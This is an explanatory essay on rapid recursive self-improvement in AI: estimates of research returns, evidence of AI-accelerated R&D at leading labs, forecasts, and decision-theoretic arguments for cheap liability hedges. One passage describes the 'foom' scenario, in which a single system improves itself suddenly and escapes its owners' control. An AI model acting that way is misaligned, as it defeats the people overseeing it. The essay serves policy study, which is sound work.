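# Policies that hedge against rapid recursive self-improvement in AI

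## Rapid recursive self-improvement and why its likelihood is disputed

Companies that build AI systems now use them for much of the research behind the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, years of advances could arrive within months, and lawmakers would be writing rules for harms that had already happened. Nobody knows how likely that is, so some writers propose hedges, which are rules that would bring large benefits if it happens and impose little burden if it does not.

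The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The term now means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. It is rapid if it compresses years of progress into months or less, and "intelligence explosion" is now a synonym for the rapid kind. People use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, which causes a fair amount of needless disagreement. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps the term for research that runs with no human intervention, while some companies apply it to any feedback from AI on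 model improvement, according to the Associated Press's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

### How the loop works

Researchers improve an AI model by repeatedly proposing a change to the software or training data, writing the code, running an experiment on a large computer, and keeping the change if it helps. A model that can take over part of this cycle adds to the research workforce. Once it has helped produce a better model, the company can use that one for the same research almost immediately. The new model handles tasks the old one could not, works faster, or costs less to run, which lets the company run more copies. The effective workforce grows without any hiring and can reach the next improvement sooner.

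*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent account. Its authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. The paper concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods on a roughly constant stock of chips. Better chips would also help, but they depend on factories that take years to build.

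Much of the concern comes from the number of AI researchers that could run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. If the token count is off by a factor of ten, the figure could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, which nobody can yet check.

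### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. Economists describe the balance between added effort and harder problems with the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles, over the long run, each time research effort doubles.

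If AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the workforce. When r is above 1, the larger workforce makes each doubling faster than the last, and progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

The algebra is short. Write A for software quality and E for effective research labour. Chan and colleagues use a form common in the economics of innovation:

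dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r.

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 analysis of historical data from three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and the difference of 0.39 means that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the time software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. On these numbers, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which software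 progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation measures time from full automation, which has not happened. It also holds r constant, leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, and treats each gain in efficiency as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. I also see a problem with the arithmetic itself.

If the same series continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, so the tenfold mark at 17 months is close to the point where the equations stop describing anything real. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equations break down in the limit and that economists have tested them only against growth of a few percent a year.

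The estimates of r are also imprecise. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop fades. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly alongside software. If some of the progress credited to researchers required that extra computing power, the true r is lower. Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. Most studies leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and counting researchers ignores the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

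### Four frictions

The friction that r measures is diminishing returns, which are well documented outside AI. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Central estimates of r above 1 imply that an automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. These estimates are much less informative about the other three frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss.

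One possible bottleneck is the supply of computing power and data. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. The limited evidence available suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not remove the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and large training runs alike. It is unknown whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but some improvements bring large gains only at scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little.

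The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from its own successful attempts. This method suits AI research, because a program can measure whether a change makes training faster, but it suits biology less, because feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Progress could therefore accelerate sharply inside AI companies while medicine advances much more slowly.

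People disagree most about tasks that resist automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* identifies judgment as the remaining gap, especially in choosing which problems to work on. To test whether the gap is closing, Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its Claude models for a better next step. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, these figures track improvement between models but cannot show that Claude has better judgment than a researcher in ordinary work.

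Salvaggio doubts that the gap will close on its own. Salvaggio argues that much of the recent progress comes from a training method that rewards answers a machine can check, and that skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to deciding what to study. In one experiment Salvaggio cites, agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, and the researchers who had submitted the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Anthropic's own results are more consistent with this finding than the difference in tone suggests. In another of the company's tests, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on an AI safety problem, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring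 rules.

Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental anyway, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never learns to judge which problems are worth working on. Theoretical work that Chan and colleagues cite finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. No one has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

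The last friction is the time needed for training, which can be three months or more for a large run. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. The calculation therefore works only if most gains reach the automated researchers without a full-length training run each time. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model after its initial training, and they can make training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either approach would help.

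### The evidence in late 2026

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the model-testing nonprofit METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

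Code is only part of research, and in September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and had Claude rate how far AI carried out each type of task, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, but ran none of it fully autonomously. The Associated Press explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Because Claude did the grading, the exact level is uncertain, but a lenient grader would not easily explain such a steep rise unless the grading changed during that period.

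The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

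METR also guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which is its least reliable number. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiments also need compute, and that companies have good reason to give researchers more of it when they get more done. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Accounting for the extra experimental compute in this model reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

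Even a firm doubling would be far from an intelligence explosion. It would also leave r unsettled, since people still direct the research and r matters most once they no longer do. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Measurement may not settle the matter in time. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

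In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors, which could matter a great deal without raising the overall rate of progress. The lab's assessment may also have changed. Either way, the October figures suggest that a high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean faster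 progress.

### What the forecasts are about

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecast dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The researcher Ege Erdil gave estimates the same month in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) for its June 2026 study *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

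| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
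| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

Only Erdil's 20% is a probability of an intelligence explosion itself. The AI Futures Project's date is for AI replacing the best researchers, which is a precondition for an explosion, and what happens after that depends on r and the frictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone could be reached at any speed. It also covers every desk job, so a panellist could answer 2050 and still expect AI research to be automated long before then. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment.

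Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Such a projection assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which Salvaggio disputes. The disagreement predates the 2026 data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on it in July 2025, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* sets out the assumptions behind the competing views.

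### Foom, broader acceleration and the law

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use the word "foom" for the extreme case, in which one system improves itself suddenly and escapes its owners' control. The loop that METR measured instead runs through whole companies, with their staff, data centres and successive models, and shows up in records over months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. The term "intelligence explosion" refers only to the pace of progress, so one could grow out of this broader process without foom. A reader who finds foom far-fetched may still think it quite possible that years of progress will happen in months.

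The pace matters to law because institutions do not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead and held its meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. AISI similarly worries that AI capabilities could outpace the work of measuring them, assessing their risks and testing safeguards. At ten times today's pace, a bill that took two years to pass would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress at the current rate, and anyone harmed in the meantime could rely only on the older law.

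## The case for cheap rules under uncertainty

Lawmakers who want rules in force before rapid recursive self-improvement ("foom") begins must write them while informed people still disagree about whether it will happen. In the blog post *Foom Liability*, Robin Hanson, who worries less than many about a sudden AI catastrophe, proposed that such rules should bring big benefits if the risk of foom is high and impose low costs if it is low. He dislikes policies that depend heavily on anyone's risk estimate, including his own, and wants ones likely to raise total welfare over a wide range of assumptions. One such policy, which he offered as a compromise, is extra damages for AI accidents that come close to a catastrophe.

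Hanson states the criterion in a few lines. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Informed people disagree widely about how likely rapid recursive self-improvement is, and they will still disagree when the time comes to act.
2. A policy should therefore do acceptably well across the range of credible estimates, instead of depending on one of them.
3. Some rules would greatly reduce the harm if rapid self-improvement happens and would cost little if it does not.
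4. Across that range, these rules do better than the alternatives, which are to do nothing or to forbid the research.
5. So lawmakers should adopt such rules now.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can adopt no rule, adopt a hedge, or ban companies from using AI to do AI research. The numbers below are illustrative losses in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss with rapid self-improvement | Loss without it |
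|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1000 | 0 |
| Hedge | 600 | 5 |
| Ban | 300 | 400 |

If rapid self-improvement happens, the hedge prevents 400 units of harm and the ban prevents 700, though neither removes the danger completely. If it does not happen, the hedge wastes 5 units, while under the ban the country gives up 400 units of useful research.

Let p be the probability of rapid recursive self-improvement. The expected loss of each policy is its average loss, weighted by probability:

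No rule: 1000p

Hedge: 600p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 595p

Ban: 300p + 400(1 − p) = 400 − 100p

The hedge has a lower expected loss than no rule when 5 + 595p < 1000p, which means p is above 5/405, or about 1.2%. This is the hedge's break-even probability against doing nothing. For any rule that adds c to the loss if rapid self-improvement never comes and reduces the loss by b if it does, that probability is c/(b + c). For the ban it is 400/1100, or about 36%. The hedge has a lower expected loss than the ban when 5 + 595p < 400 − 100p, which means p is below 395/695, or about 57%.

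| Probability | No rule | Hedge | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.6 | 399.9 |
| 2% | 20 | 16.9 | 398 |
| 20% | 200 | 124 | 380 |
| 50% | 500 | 302.5 | 350 |
| 80% | 800 | 481 | 320 |

Someone who puts the probability of rapid recursive self-improvement at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% should both choose the hedge, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. The same is true for someone at 20%, the probability Ege Erdil gave for an intelligence explosion before 2029.

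However, people who think the probability is high give up much more under this compromise than people who think it is low. A person who thinks it is 0.1% would prefer no rule, but gives up less than 5 units by accepting the hedge. A person who thinks it is 80% gives up 161 units by accepting the hedge instead of the ban. That person's best reason to accept is that the ban may not be politically achievable, in which case the hedge saves 319 units compared with no rule. Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than Hanson, took roughly this view. Hanson quotes him as saying that he could see the liability rule helping if it applied worldwide.

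### Whose estimate counts

The premise that disagreement will last has good support. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that individual forecasters are themselves very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon, gave an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own interval for AI that transforms the world is 3 to 100 years. He also cites Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 and the AI Futures Project had also moved its dates earlier, so the gap between forecasters remained wide.

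Ord warns policymakers against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick the most convenient credible estimate, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it will not. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord expects it to persist until the events begin, when only blunt and hurried measures will be left. These forecasts concern when advanced AI will arrive, and how fast it will then improve itself is at least as uncertain.

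The premise that policy should not depend on anyone's estimate is too strong if taken literally. The hedge also depends on an estimate, since it is worse than no rule for anyone whose estimate is below 1.2%. Hanson's approach replaces a precise estimate with a wide range, which is real progress, but some people's estimates fall outside it. *Foom Liability* itself asks only for good results over "a wide range of parameter values", which is more defensible than the literal premise.

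The Effective Altruism Forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable people should give at least a 1% chance to superintelligence within five years, and that 1% is enough to justify precautions. One commenter replied that the chance in any single decade is far below 1%, because current language models lack abilities that general intelligence would require. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes such a low estimate harder to defend.

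At exactly 1%, the post's own figure, the hedge in the worked example does slightly worse than having no rule, with an expected loss of almost 11 compared with 10. A small chance of disaster can justify a precaution only if the loss the precaution causes is small enough relative to the harm it prevents. The same commenter objected that AI safety work is not tractable, meaning that it would do little to reduce the risk even if the risk were real. This objection concerns b in the break-even formula rather than the probability p, so agreeing on p would not answer it.

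A more technical objection is that lawmakers could average the estimates. Averaging 2% and 50% gives 26%, which also favours the hedge. But someone must decide how much weight each forecaster gets, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about the weights for the same reasons. They can adopt the hedge without agreeing on the weights, as long as the estimates of everyone who matters fall within the range that favours it.

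### Choosing without a probability

Decision theorists have methods for people who cannot agree on a probability. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the standard ones, which begin by eliminating dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Almost everyone accepts this step, because choosing the dominated option risks a worse outcome with no chance of a better one.

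No policy in the example dominates any other. With rapid self-improvement, the ban does best, the hedge second and having no rule worst. Without it, the order reverses. If the hedge had no downside compared with having no rule, it would dominate that option, and we could choose between the two without considering probability. Hanson's criterion is close to this, but it allows a tiny loss in one column in exchange for a large gain in the other. Because of that loss, the choice still depends on probability or some substitute for it.

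For the options that survive, Dominitz and Manski stress that there is no uniquely best way to choose, only reasonable ways. Minimising expected loss is one, but it requires a probability. Two well-known alternatives do without. If L(c, s) is the loss from policy c in state s, they are:

Maximin: choose the policy c with the smallest value of max over s of L(c, s)

Minimax regret: choose the policy c with the smallest value of max over s of [L(c, s) − min over d of L(d, s)]

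Maximin is named for maximising the minimum welfare, which here means making the worst loss as small as possible. The expression in square brackets is regret, how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy for that state, where d ranges over all available policies. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 because maximin considers only the worst case, even when little can be done about it.

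| Policy | Worst loss | Regret with rapid self-improvement | Regret without it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Hedge | 600 | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| Ban | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The ban is the maximin choice because its worst loss, 400, is the smallest of any option's. This is a strange kind of caution, since the ban does worst when the danger never existed. It would still be the maximin choice if the chance of rapid self-improvement were one in a million, even though the expected loss would then be about 400 for the ban and 5 for the hedge.

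The hedge is the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 300. The ban's largest regret is the loss it causes if rapid self-improvement doesn't happen. If that loss falls below 300, the ban becomes the minimax-regret choice. This would be true at a loss of 250, for example, even though someone who put the probability of rapid self-improvement at 10% and minimised expected loss would still choose the hedge by a wide margin.

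A worse problem with using minimax regret to support Hanson is that the hedge's low cost of 5 units doesn't affect the result. If the hedge cost 299 units without rapid self-improvement, its largest regret would still be 300, and minimax regret would still recommend it. Yet at that cost the hedge would not have the lowest expected loss at any probability of rapid self-improvement. Having no rule would be better below about 36%, and the ban would be better above that. Minimax regret favours the middle option in this table, which happens to be cheap.

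The choice also depends on which other policies are available. The options could include a worldwide halt to all advanced AI research, with a loss of 100 if rapid self-improvement happens and 900 if it does not. Adding the halt lowers the best achievable loss with rapid self-improvement from 300 to 100, so the hedge's regret in that case rises to 500. The ban's largest regret is still 400, and the halt's is 900. The minimax regret choice therefore switches from the hedge to the ban, even though the halt itself is not chosen.

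Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe this defect as a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. They warn that firms bidding for infrastructure projects could game the process by submitting extra proposals. Campaigners for a ban could likewise influence the government's choice by getting a harsher measure included in its analysis.

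They also warn that planners who adopt minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead select a few scenarios arbitrarily. Suppose an analyst adds a scenario in which every loss from rapid self-improvement is three times as large. The hedge's regret there is 900 and the ban's is zero, so the ban becomes the minimax-regret choice however improbable the scenario is, even though a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance would barely affect expected losses.

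Planners still have reasons to like minimax regret. It doesn't let a disaster in which every option does equally badly determine the choice, and public bodies can follow it without seeming to favour anyone. When Anderson and Zachary drew random costs for three options in two equally likely scenarios, it also did slightly better than minimising the worst cost, with an average cost of 0.329 against 0.343. But theorists going back to Savage have shown that anyone who satisfies certain plausible axioms must act as if they had probabilities and were maximising expected utility, so a rule that avoids probabilities will violate one of those axioms in some cases.

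Dominitz and Manski are less troubled by this than by people who assume knowledge they lack, a habit they call "incredible certitude". When opposing camps do it, they produce "dueling certitudes", a term that fits many arguments about foom. The objection also applies to a planner who considers only one possible future, since the chosen policy can change markedly with the set of states considered. None of these methods shows that a cheap rule is the right choice whatever one believes. The hedge does well in the example because moderate probabilities favour it, and because the options include a costly ban but no cheap rule stricter than the hedge.

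### Precaution against catastrophe

Worst-case reasoning also has a long history in law, as the precautionary principle. In its strongest form, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that the strong form gives no guidance because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing.

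A principle that forbids any step with a serious possible downside also forbids all three policies in the worked example, so it cannot help anyone choose among them. Adopting no rule risks a loss of 1000. The ban risks a loss of 400, which could include treatments that patients never get because research was slower. The hedge leaves 600 of the potential harm in place.

Sunstein does defend precaution in a narrower setting. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution's costs are immediate and its benefits come much later. Third, risk, where planners know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they do not.

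Only the last of these supports maximin, and so the ban. The first supports doing the expected-loss calculation properly, which favours the hedge over most of the range. The second explains why a government might adopt neither the hedge nor the ban. Sunstein's limited principle therefore gives good reason to do something about a possible intelligence explosion but little guidance on how strict to be.

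Sunstein's other ideas are closer to Hanson's. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it can be worth spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, and describes precaution as a plea for a kind of regulatory insurance. He denies that this justifies a general precautionary principle, because nobody can insure against every risk at once. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later, which he calls buying an "option".

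An option is valuable only if its holder learns enough in time to use it. Regulators who can study a slowly accumulating pollutant for decades have a good chance of learning enough in time. If Ord is right that the uncertainty about AI will last until the changes are already under way, an option that requires a new law before anyone can use it is worth much less. Lawmakers would need to decide in advance what happens when a particular warning sign appears.

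### Looking for the futures in which a rule fails

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a practical alternative called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual approach, "predict-then-act", in which analysts agree on a forecast and then find the best policy for it. When the forecast is contested, the parties tend either to deadlock over it or to become overconfident and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

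Robust decision making runs the analysis in the opposite direction. Participants first agree on their goals, the available policies and what they don't know. Analysts then use a computer model to test a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They use statistics to identify the conditions under which the policy fails, revise it to handle those conditions, and test it again. They are looking for a policy that performs well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

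One of RAND's clients was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and left out climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases and counted it as a failure if total costs were at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Three of the six uncertain factors caused the failures, and only in combination: at least 10% less precipitation, a drop of 3% or more in the share of rain reaching the aquifers, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than expected.

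The agency could improve the plan without first deciding how likely that combination was. Failures fell to about 30 when it kept the same early steps but checked supply and demand every five years and adjusted the plan if the gap grew too large. The agency chose a version with some additional early investment, which failed in 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the result. Hanson hopes for this kind of agreement, although AI companies would presumably find new liabilities harder to accept than those ratepayers found a water plan.

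A second case shows how a single forecast can mislead. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know if the support would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded that the programme would be costly. With almost any other level of compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

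Expected-value analysis combines all the uncertainties into one number for each policy and ranks the policies by that number. Robust decision making delays the ranking and first identifies what someone would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. The two break-even points in the worked example are simple cases of this. Someone who prefers no rule to the hedge must believe the probability is below 1.2%, and someone who prefers the ban to the hedge must believe it is above 57%. A full analysis would vary the losses as well as the probability and look for combinations in which the hedge does badly. This might happen if enforcement is weak or the hedge's cost is badly underestimated.

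The method still requires judgement, because analysts choose which assumptions to vary and how far. The number of failed cases is also not a probability of failure. But the method tests hundreds of cases, so its result depends much less on any one scenario than a minimax regret result based on two or three.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three versions of robust decision making on a problem that partly resembles the AI case. In their simulation, a community gains from adding pollution to a lake, but past an unknown threshold the lake may deteriorate irreversibly. The three robust versions led to similar strategies, which could be preferable to the expected-utility strategy provided that the uncertainty was deep enough and the set of possible policies rich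 enough. The range of policies matters because if a government considers only a ban and no rule at all, no method of analysis will find it a good hedge.

Several writers have applied this approach to AI. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies and governments that cannot agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell one another how they would respond to evidence of one. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of RAND compares AI strategies across four hypothetical futures with different levels of damage from AI accidents. Jackson concludes that the ability to withstand and recover from such accidents is useful in all four futures, and more so as the accidents become more severe and spread more easily. Both works describe a general approach without the large set of model runs that made the water study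 persuasive.

### Whether cheap rules exist

The argument fails if no real policy resembles the hedge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among the most prominent sceptics of rapid transformation, argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* series that drastic interventions designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts a recursive self-improvement loop within two to ten years, which would make such calculations moot. The two sides can both be right about the policy they fear, because in the worked example one is worried about the ban's 400 and the other about the 1000 with no rule.

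In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan treat an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic processes. They also expect such measures to expand. A government trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading might begin with limits on a few models, then find that it needs licences, controls on openly released models and restrictions on research.

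Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software to keep it from criminals, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed many of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. In the 1990s, few people could have estimated what the restrictions would cost if they lasted. A hedge that appears to cost 5 units may likewise lead to restrictions that cost far more, so lawmakers should count the costs of likely extensions and consider an expiry date.

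Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to invest in resilience, such as better cyber defences for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. These measures also reduce harm from ordinary criminals and accidents. If those ordinary benefits exceed the cost, the measure is a net gain in the column without rapid self-improvement. It is then better than doing nothing whether or not rapid self-improvement happens, so nobody needs to estimate a probability to support it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly look for ways to avoid disaster on any path to advanced AI without restricting the pace of development.

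Resilience measures are inexpensive, but it is unclear how much of the 1000-unit loss they would prevent. Patching hospital computers is clearly useful against today's attackers, but it may do little against AI systems that make years' worth of progress in a few months.

Kapoor and Narayanan also list measures that people on both sides accept, namely transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They add that the US federal government has taken no concrete action even on these. One explanation, from Mengesha, is that everyone shares the benefits of preparation while a few companies bear the costs, so each company prefers that others pay. In laboratory games about climate change, players who were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome and understood the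 stakes. So even a cheap rule that almost everyone could accept may need a government to impose it.

### How large a premium is worth paying

If a hedge is like insurance, lawmakers need some idea of a reasonable premium. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates a premium for the risk of human extinction from AI. US agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

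In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk that arrives at the end of a fixed period. If s is the share spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by annual consumption. With what Jones considers cautious values, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so it would be worth spending almost 2% of GDP. The full model lets the effectiveness of spending change with the amount spent. Its main assumptions are these:

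| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that any amount of spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

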